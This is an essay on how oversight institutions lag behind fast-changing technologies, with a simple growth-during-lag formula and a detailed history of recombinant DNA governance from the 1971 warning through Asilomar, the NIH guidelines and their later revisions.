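# How fast safety institutions adapt compared with the technologies they oversee

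## What does it mean for oversight to keep pace with a technology?

Governments, courts and research funders oversee new technologies through rules such as safety standards, licences, bans and conditions on grants. Making a rule takes months or years, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the "pacing problem" in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he described it as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

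The claim is partly about technology. The cost of reading DNA, for instance, fell about 100,000-fold in roughly a decade. It is also about lawmaking, which has slowed in some places. US agencies must now produce far more analysis before a rule can survive a court challenge, and a legislature that has passed a statute may not return to it for decades. Legal scholars still dispute how much American rulemaking has slowed, and much of the evidence for the pacing problem consists of striking cases and remarks by experts in many fields that the law is behind. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes a recent case. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained no definition of general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, and negotiators were still arguing over how to cover it in the last weeks of talks in 2023. A case like this shows that a gap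 existed, but comparing its size with that of other gaps requires some measure.

To keep pace with a technology, a regulator has to know what to regulate as well as act quickly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980 as the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that a technology is controllable in its early stages, when too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but that by the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". A shorter version of his appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". For example, a city council in 1900 could have planned its streets freely but didn't know what car traffic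 would do to them. Later councils know the effects of traffic, but their cities already have suburbs that are hard to reach on foot.

The Collingridge dilemma would remain even if lawmakers could act overnight, because they lack knowledge early in a technology's development. A rule made very quickly may be badly aimed, so there is a case for waiting. Collingridge thought people could still act despite the dilemma. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can detect and correct cheaply, such as many small plants instead of a few enormous ones. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) went further and questioned the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to steer technology. The dilemma is best read as a warning about a common pattern that has exceptions.

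### The four parts of oversight lag

Oversight lag is the time between a capability or warning appearing and a working rule that covers it. An invented example separates its parts.

Suppose that shops begin to sell cheap drones that can climb as high as an airliner. Pilots complain to different offices, and the aviation regulator sees no pattern until month 10. Those ten months are the *recognition lag*. Officials, airlines and drone makers then argue for 14 months, the *decision lag*, before they agree that every drone heavier than 250 grams must carry a chip that stops it at 120 metres. The rule takes effect after another 12 months, the *implementation lag*, because factories need time to fit the chip and inspectors need equipment to check it. In total, 36 months pass between the first sale and a working rule.

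In month 50 the makers bring out a 200-gram drone that flies just as high. Nobody has broken or repealed the rule, but each month it covers a smaller share of the drones in the sky. Political scientists use the term institutional drift for cases where an institution's rules stay the same while the world changes, so that they cover less and less of what matters. The regulator lowers the weight limit in month 68, and the 18-month delay since the new model appeared is the *revision lag*. The lag for a first rule is the sum of the time taken by recognition, decision and implementation. When the facts change, the regulator has to go through all three stages again.

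Revision is easy to neglect because an existing rule makes the matter look settled. In 1958, the US Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Later tests suggested that at least half of all chemicals can cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. The same weakness appears in newer fields. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* points out that a legal system may call for caution but have no procedure for reviewing its rules as the technology changes.

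Drafters can try to avoid later revisions by making a law "technology-neutral." The drone rule, for example, might have applied to "any unmanned aircraft" without specifying a weight in grams. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses examined such drafting techniques and concluded that they can secure proper treatment for the technologies that exist when the law passes, but do not work when technology keeps changing. She thinks it matters more whether the wider legal system can keep treating technologies fairly and effectively as they evolve.

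### How much a technology grows during the lag

Whether 36 months is a long time depends on how much the technology changes over that period. Bridge-builders can spend six years on one project, but in 2001 a US appeals court judging six-year-old conduct by Microsoft remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

A simple formula captures the difference. Let *d* be the number of months in which a capability doubles, and *L* the oversight lag in months. During the lag the capability doubles *L/d* times, so by the time the rule works it has grown by a factor of

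2^(L/d)

With a lag of 36 months, the result runs from trivial to enormous:

| Doubling time (*d*) | Doublings in 36 months | Growth before the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 18 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 6 months | 6 | 64 times |

Suppose a regulator in each row takes three years to study the technology, draft a rule and enforce it. In the top row, the technology will still be recognisable by then, and the delay may do no harm. In the bottom row, the technology on sale will be 64 times as capable as the one the rule was written for.

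Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so the 8 in the table becomes 64 when *d* falls from 12 months to 6. An institution that keeps working at the same speed can therefore fall far behind just because the technology has sped up. Shortening the lag also matters more when the technology is fast. Cutting six months from any part of the 36-month lag reduces the growth factor from 64 to 32 at a six-month doubling time, but only from 2 to about 1.8 at a 36-month doubling time.

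The formula also gives the longest lag that holds growth to a factor *k*, which is *d* × log₂ *k*. If a regulator can tolerate a fourfold change and the technology doubles every six months, it has 12 months to notice the problem, agree a rule and enforce it. As a rough standard, oversight keeps pace when its lag is no longer than the doubling time, so that the technology has at most doubled before the rule is enforced. The exact limit is a judgement about how much change a particular rule can absorb.

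### Three technologies from biology

Biologists and governments have already been through this process several times, and three of their cases have dates that can go into the measure.

DNA carries the hereditary instructions of living things, and *recombinant DNA* is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move a piece of DNA from one organism into another, typically a bacterium, which copies the piece each time it divides. The technique led to drugs such as manufactured insulin, but it also raised the fear that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

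*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, but the policy dispute concerns work that could make a disease-causing virus or microbe more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses threaten a pandemic, while critics fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could cause one.

A *gene drive* is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even when it doesn't benefit the animals. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The main worry is that a drive, once released, could cross borders and be very hard to recall.

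### Where the measure is weak

These cases show that capability is rarely a single number. The important advance in gene drives was a step from an idea to a drive that worked in caged insects, not a regular doubling like that of computing power. Nor can anyone say that one pathogen experiment is exactly twice as dangerous as another. Even where engineers can measure performance, the risk may depend on something else, such as how the technology is used. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that poses little danger until somebody uses it for mental health advice. Its capability has not grown. The formula is useful where a defensible number exists. Elsewhere, it is better to give the lag in months and describe what became possible during it.

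The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured lag between a technology and its oversight. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that biologists at Stanford University proposed a recombinant molecule in 1972, a committee of scientists published a letter calling for a halt to such work in 1974, and the US National Institutes of Health turned safety principles into guidelines in 1976. The lag is about four years from the proposal, or about two from the letter. If the capability had doubled every year, a rate assumed only for illustration, it would have grown 16-fold over the longer period and fourfold over the shorter one. An institution's critics will tend to pick the early date and its defenders the late one. A fair account gives both and makes clear whether the lag is measured from a capability or from a warning.

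It is also hard to date the end of a lag, because a published rule may not work. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 programmes of "soft law" for AI, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that set expectations but are not directly enforceable as law. Marchant reported in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two-thirds of them had no public mechanism for ensuring that they did what they promised. Some of those programmes may work anyway, through private checks or professional pride, but treating their publication dates alone as the end of the lag will make oversight look quicker than it was.

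### The objection that law does not trail technology

A deeper criticism is that the picture of a race is wrong. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that connected parts of a culture develop at uneven speeds, so the slower parts must constantly adjust to the quicker ones. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, traces the idea of a "law lag" to him in *Making Order* (2007). She objects that, under this idea, science sets the agenda and law only reacts. In her account each shapes the other from the start, a process she calls co-production.

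Jasanoff's best example is a case in which a judge himself described the law as unable to keep up with science. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that an inventor could patent a living, engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that courts and legislatures could no more hold back scientific inquiry by refusing patents than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the ruling, as Jasanoff observes, in effect created a new kind of commodity and opened the way to new investment and research, so the court helped to drive the inquiry that Burger said it could not hold back. Judges have a reason to describe their role more modestly, because they are supposed to apply existing law and are open to challenge if they seem to invent it.

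*CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in Issues in Science and Technology by Jasanoff, the historian of biology J. Benjamin Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha, applies this argument to recombinant DNA. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on conditions for continuing the research. They concentrated on the danger of organisms escaping from the laboratory, and relied on physical and biological barriers to contain them. They excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda, and did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. Under American law, researchers are expected to commercialise publicly funded discoveries, and NIH had never used its power to intervene over patents on work it had paid for. These political and legal choices influenced which products companies developed and who could afford them.

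Hurlbut has since argued that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he grants that the model may win public acquiescence for a while but holds that it has eventually bred distrust. Blue and Hogan spell out what he, Jasanoff and other critics imply about timing, which is that the public and its regulators are always catching up when experts define the problem first and everyone else waits for their answer. On this view, the way people set up oversight causes some of the lag.

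The criticism is a strong objection to treating technology as something that develops on its own schedule while legislators can only react, but a much weaker objection to measuring delay. The year a laboratory achieved something and the year an enforceable rule covered it are both facts, whatever forces shaped the laboratory. The *Chakrabarty* decision, for example, came eight years after the inventor applied for his patent. The criticism does rule out assuming that the interval between two such dates is a natural fact about law. Some of the delay may be unavoidable because evidence takes time to gather, but some of it is chosen, by a legislature that pays for research and not for inspectors, or by an agency that lets the scientists it funds act first.

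Whether oversight keeps pace depends just as much on which questions it is expected to address. The NIH guidelines of 1976 provided rules for recombinant DNA that addressed the danger of accidental escape, but they did not settle how engineered crops might affect farmers and food markets. People fought over those questions years later, when companies began to sell the seed.

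## How did recombinant DNA research get rules within three years?

Scientists who worked with recombinant DNA were the first to ask for controls on it. In June 1973 a group of them voted to request an official inquiry, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released guidelines for the research it funded. No accident had prompted these steps, and nobody had yet sold a product. The three-year count excludes an earlier warning that one biologist gave another by telephone.

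On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, rang Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg's student Janet Mertz had told Pollack's summer class about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the part of the experiment that worried them that autumn. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, so he writes as a participant.

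Berg's decision stopped one experiment, but the technique kept improving. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed that joined DNA could replicate inside bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that Berg's restraint over tumour viruses gave Cohen and Boyer an opportunity, because they could use the same methods on other material.

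Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the participants needed about half an hour to vote for a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, and they agreed to publish it. The whole sequence took five years:

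| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | Pollack warns Berg | – |
| June 1972 | Mertz makes joined DNA by the easier method | 12 |
| March 1973 | Cohen and Boyer get joined DNA to copy itself in bacteria | 9 |
| June 1973 | Gordon Conference votes for a public letter | 3 |
| July 1974 | Berg's committee calls for a moratorium | 13 |
| October 1974 | NIH charters the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) | 3 |
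| February 1975 | Asilomar conference; RAC adopts interim rules | 4 |
| June 1976 | NIH releases its guidelines | 16 |

The lag is therefore 60 months from the first warning, 39 from the first working demonstration in bacteria and 36 from the Gordon Conference vote. Recognition was very quick measured from the demonstration, since specialists raised the alarm three months later, but slow measured from Pollack's call, because the worry stayed among a small circle of biologists for two years. Berg organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973, but its published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

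Much of the decision lag was spent waiting for a committee to meet. Singer and Söll sent their letter in July 1973, but the committee that the Academy asked Berg to form did not meet until April 1974. It then decided what to recommend in one day.

### The moratorium

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories also urged caution over putting any animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of scientists. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile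 experiments might never take place.

Their appeal soon became known as the Berg letter. According to *DOOMSDAY*, a contemporary article in Time, nothing comparable had happened since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Some biologists resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, read a misprinted version that seemed to ban his long-standing research and complained of its pompous tone. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

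Researchers appear to have kept to the moratorium. The physician and policy scholar Robert Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation, and Fredrickson describes none. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists observed it universally, but they were judging their own project and nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say only that no violation is known. The moratorium was also easy to obey because it covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, and because Cohen and Boyer, whose laboratories were best placed to do the work, had signed the letter.

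### How the Asilomar scheme worked

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether and how to end the pause. They had almost no data on the danger. Their solution was to rank experiments by estimated risk and match each rank with a level of containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out this scheme that June. It included both physical containment, through laboratory equipment and working habits, and biological containment, through bacteria and DNA carriers that could barely survive or spread outside the laboratory.

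| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA of bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Staff-only access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, cabinets for work that creates spray | Existing organisms, with safer ones as they became available |
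| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filters and low air pressure, so that air flows inwards | Organisms much less able to multiply outside |
| High | Work that might produce a severely dangerous organism | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested organisms that grow only in the laboratory |

The participants put off altogether any experiment that used DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms, used genes for toxins, or involved more than ten litres of culture that could make something harmful.

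People with very different fears could accept this scheme because they did not have to agree on how likely an escaped organism was to do harm before work could start. The danger is *e* × *h*, where *e* is the chance that an organism escapes and *h* is the chance that it then does harm. Nobody at Asilomar knew *h*, and one biologist might have put it at one in a thousand while another said one in a million. But containment reduces *e*, whatever the value of *h*. NIH later defined one grade of weakened *E. coli* as bacteria of which only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. If such bacteria cut the chance of escape by the same factor, the first biologist's estimate of the danger with them would be 100,000 times lower than the second's estimate without them.

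The scheme was also openly provisional. Berg and colleagues called the rankings "interim assignments", proposed annual meetings to reassess them, and wanted the strictest standards at the start. Worried scientists got strong barriers while the risks were unknown, and sceptics could expect the rules to loosen if the danger proved imaginary.

Ranking still required judgement, and a mistake would lead to the wrong precautions. One working group proposed three levels of hazard with subclasses, and Fredrickson thought it had assigned containment to them arbitrarily. When Anderson asked members of another group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had little such experience. The reasoning also applies only to accidents. Weakened bacteria make an accidental escape less likely, but they do not stop somebody who wants to make a dangerous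 organism and can choose a sturdier host.

The scheme's logic helped it win agreement, but so did the prospect of outside control. On the last evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might get final authority over their rules. In Fredrickson's account, this hardened their resolve to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. With the conference due to end at noon, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole text, and only four or five people voted against it. Cohen was one of them, and protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, also voted no, though he had signed the Berg letter seven months before.

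### From a statement to a condition of funding

The RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference and adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH could move this fast because it had been involved throughout, as the conference's main funder and through an official who had observed the planning. The lag from the Gordon Conference vote was 20 months to these interim rules and 36 months to the full guidelines.

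The committee and NIH then spent 16 months on the full version. It kept the principle of matching containment to risk but used two separate scales. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three biological levels, EK1 to EK3. At EK3, researchers had to feed their weakened bacteria to animals to confirm that the bacteria were safe.

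NIH imposed these duties without a new law from Congress. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the country and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. An agency can attach conditions to its own grants much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. Scientists were also used to NIH committees judging their proposals.

The weakness of this method is that it binds only laboratories that receive NIH money, and some speakers at a public hearing on the draft objected that privately funded laboratories would be exempt. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that laboratories without NIH funding followed the rules voluntarily.

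Genentech's history suggests that the guidelines influenced private research, though not always as NIH intended. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the strictest kind. Boyer did not want to work in one, so the company had chemists build an artificial gene, which was exempt from the restrictions on natural human DNA. Yi quotes one of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, recalling that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The company chose this method to avoid a burden, but the method also avoided the unknown stretches of human DNA that had worried people at Asilomar.

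Patent licensing offered another way to apply the rules to companies. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had endorsed. When scientists challenged Cohen about this in 1976, he said Stanford would require industrial licensees to obey the NIH guidelines. Yi doubts that patents controlled much, and points to the race to copy the insulin gene, in which a university laboratory funded by NIH broke the rules.

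That breach took place at UCSF in early 1977. Two researchers used a DNA carrier that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified, because they had misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the bacteria and did not destroy them until March. The public heard about it in September from a reporter at the journal *Science*. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, but Cook-Deegan notes that a federal judge later relied on facts that both investigations had missed. NIH's recombinant DNA office described itself at the time as "desperately understaffed".

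NIH had little means of discovering what the scientists it funded were doing, but once it acted, its control of grants gave it a powerful way to punish them. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who thought the dangers imaginary, had to stop his NIH-funded recombinant DNA work for five months while investigators looked into a missing agreement. They then cleared him of breaking the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, knowingly violated the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department, and several of his grants ended early.

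### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the new methods. Berg's final guest list consisted almost entirely of leading molecular biologists, with a few lawyers. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not invite him after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who controls research. Signer belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. On the third day, members of the group circulated an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

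Hurlbut sees this self-regulation as the source of later distrust. The historian Susan Wright goes further in an email reprinted in *spineless again*, an advocacy newsletter from Biosafety Now. She argues that the conference served to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

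Berg and Singer replied that they had narrowed the agenda deliberately. They wrote that four days left no time for more, that public health was the urgent matter, and that it was premature to debate applications that were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". The point about time is persuasive, because the participants barely managed to agree on containment before lunch on the last day. A debate on eugenics or weapons would have needed other experts and could hardly have produced a table of laboratory precautions. States also had another place to deal with weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, took effect a month later.

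The claim that applications were remote is weaker, because it was reasonable for the genetic engineering of humans but not for commerce. Stanford had already filed its patent application, and Boyer had been thinking about making insulin since 1974. Berg knew of the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, so most participants debated the risks without knowing that two prominent colleagues were seeking commercial rights.

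Other scholars admire the process. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits its success to researchers' willingness to pause and their openness towards other disciplines, the media and the public. That praise fits the published letters of 1973 and 1974 better than the Asilomar conference. Some scientists complain instead that the exercise disrupted their work for nothing. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos lists this as one of three rival memories of Asilomar. The other two are that it was a model of responsibility and that it was an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

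### Cambridge and Congress

The public debate that the organisers had put aside began as soon as NIH finished its guidelines. In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for work at P3, the second-strictest level. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council held crowded hearings where biologists disagreed about the danger. The council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After months of testimony the board recommended that research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council lifted its moratorium in February 1977 and applied the rules to all such research in the city, including work that NIH did not fund.

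Cambridge took about seven months, as long as scientists took to get from the Berg letter to Asilomar. Its residents reached a similar conclusion and covered research that NIH could not. They had the advantage of starting from finished guidelines, which laypeople would have taken far longer to write. Even so, their work is evidence that involving the public need not make oversight slow or hostile to research.

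Other towns and states also took up the issue, and Cook-Deegan records that several other localities passed ordinances imposing their own moratoria. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong about local government when it states that none of the decade's federal, state or local proposals became law.

The statement is right about Congress. By March 1977 members had introduced two bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and most observers assumed that one would pass. That month the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum in Washington, where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and Vellucci complained that nobody had invited him. Fourteen more bills followed over the next few years. Scientists, including Cohen, campaigned against legislation. The case for a law weakened as experiments continued without harm and NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. None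 of the sixteen bills passed, so whether recombinant DNA research came under federal oversight still depended on who funded the research.

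## How were the recombinant DNA rules revised afterwards?

While Congress debated its bills, NIH was trying to revise the guidelines it had just issued. The RAC began work on a new version in January 1977, and it took effect on 2 January 1979. The revision took 24 months, compared with 16 months from the Asilomar conference to the first guidelines.

### Rules with no amendment procedure

In 1976 NIH promised to revise the guidelines often but set no procedure for doing so. It had chosen guidelines over regulations partly because guidelines are easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Yet Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, conceded that the rules were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science expanded. NIH had not given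 itself discretion to make even minor changes, and scientists needed its approval before altering any ongoing project. The delay was partly excusable, since the heavy procedures of regulatory agencies might also have made it hard to respond to new information.

The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, thought the lack of an agreed procedure for amending the first guidelines did more damage than their strictness. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he suggests that without such a procedure, a proposal to change the guidelines could look like an attempt to violate them. The December 1977 hearing on the first draft revision supports his view. Some speakers attacked particular containment levels, but most critics objected to the process.

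NIH revised the rules through two rounds of drafting and consultation. It published a complete rewrite in September 1977, held a hearing that December, called further meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases, and published a second version in July 1978. Talbot, a senior NIH official, records in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that this version filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The health department's chief lawyer held another hearing in September, and the department approved the text that December.

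Fredrickson had issued the 1976 guidelines before completing the environmental assessment that American law requires for major federal actions. He did so because the assessment could have taken years and scientists were becoming less willing to keep to the agreements made at Asilomar. His decision shortened the wait for the first rules, but NIH had to defend them in court while it was trying to revise them. By the time NIH finished the assessment in October 1977, the environmental group Friends of the Earth had sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff had sued to block an NIH safety experiment. The government won the second case in March 1978, partly because it could show the court the finished assessment.

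### The evidence on *E. coli*

Fredrickson judged that, within six months of their release, the guidelines clearly needed revision. Molecular biologists had written them with little advice from specialists in infectious disease. NIH's advisers tried to correct this in June 1977 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts reviewed old and new information about *E. coli* K-12. Most recombinant DNA experiments used this laboratory strain, which descends from bacteria taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s.

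Talbot reports that the Falmouth experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson wrote that specialists in infection understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an *epidemic* pathogen. His claim is narrower, because a bacterium that cannot spread from person to person might still harm a laboratory worker who swallows it.

Experts at the Falmouth meeting told NIH that they judged *h*, the chance of harm after an escape, to be very low for K-12, the most common host, at least for epidemics. If they were right, strict physical barriers around K-12 were adding little safety.

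Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two virologists at NIH, tested directly whether recombinant bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal. They and their colleagues inserted DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened E. coli K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The test was sensitive because polyoma infects mice very easily. In the main series, live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some preparations of the recombinant DNA caused infection when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The result was reassuring, although it concerned one virus and one kind of host.

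The team did not publish its findings in *Science* until March 1979, two months after the revised rules took effect. The guidelines had required the strictest class of laboratory for the work, and the lawsuit over it had lasted ten months. Fredrickson later wrote that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

The first relaxation therefore rested mainly on the Falmouth judgement and the absence of accidents. A clean record from laboratories with strong barriers is weak evidence about what would happen without them, so the Falmouth judgement mattered more. The record became more persuasive as NIH lowered the barriers and still nothing went wrong. In 1983 Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard. NIH had also adopted a formal risk-assessment plan in September 1979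 and updated it in 1981.

### How the new procedure worked

Talbot thought the 1978 revision's main achievement was perhaps the procedure it created for further changes. Anyone could send NIH a proposed amendment. NIH published it in the Federal Register at least 30 days before a RAC meeting and invited comments. The committee discussed the proposal in public, where outsiders could also speak, and voted on a recommendation. The NIH director then made the decision and published it with reasons. From June 1981, the director of one of NIH's institutes made these decisions instead.

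NIH changed the guidelines about every three months under this system. The RAC, the committee that voted on the changes, also had a broader membership than when it drafted the original rules. It began with 14 members, all scientists. The 1978 revision gave it 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each university's own biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution. Fredrickson accepted the RAC's lay members with reservations because he feared they would not grasp the technical issues, but he later supported the change.

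In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell of Stanford proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea. In December, after further argument, the RAC published a compromise based on Baltimore's proposal. Three days later NIH published a rival text at the request of Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group. Her version simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The RAC chose it in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and it took effect in April, four and a half months after publication. The first revision had taken 15 months from its first published draft to its final text.

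Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, sets out the main steps by which NIH loosened the restrictions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most experiments, and exemption for those with the least apparent risk |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, with notice to the local committee usually enough |
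| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments in other host organisms, and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules with fewer prior approvals |

According to Johnson, an estimated 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain. If that share still held in July 1981, the exemption freed roughly four-fifths of the research from the guidelines five years after NIH first issued them. NIH doesn't appear to have counted how many experiments moved to each lower level of containment.

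Even these changes were too slow for some scientists. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. But Walters estimated that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most, which suggests that the harm was limited.

In January 1980, NIH used the same procedure to add a section for private companies, which it could not compel to follow its rules. Companies could voluntarily register experiments and have their host organisms certified. The RAC reviewed proposals for large-scale production from Genentech and the drug maker Eli Lilly until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, could develop its own expertise.

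### The committee moves into gene therapy

By about 1982 the RAC had nearly finished the work the Asilomar organisers had wanted it to do. In November of that year a presidential commission on bioethics considered three options for overseeing gene therapy, in which doctors treat patients by giving them new genetic material. One option was a reformed RAC. Over the next two years the RAC gradually agreed to review proposed trials case by case, and by mid-1985 a working group under Walters had written *Points to Consider*, the framework for judging them.

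The first authorised trial began at NIH in 1990, five years after the framework was ready, so by that measure oversight arrived before the technology. Measured from Martin Cline's unauthorised attempt in 1980, oversight lagged by about five years. In both cases the RAC already had members, staff and public meetings when the new problem arrived, an advantage NIH had lacked in 1974.

The FDA built up its own knowledge of gene therapy in the early 1990s, so it and the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) were reviewing the same trials. In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, announced a plan to abolish the RAC and leave approval to the FDA. Objectors, including the American Society for Microbiology, argued that the RAC discussed trials in public, while the FDA reviewed them in private. By November, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) had proposed keeping the committee but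 cutting it from 25 members to 15.

The RAC considered the changes at three meetings before NIH issued its final decision in October 1997, 15 months after the original announcement. NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials, but the committee continued to review unusual ones in public. The amendment procedure slowed the plan and gave opponents time to change it, which preserved a public forum but also prolonged the duplication that Varmus wanted to remove.

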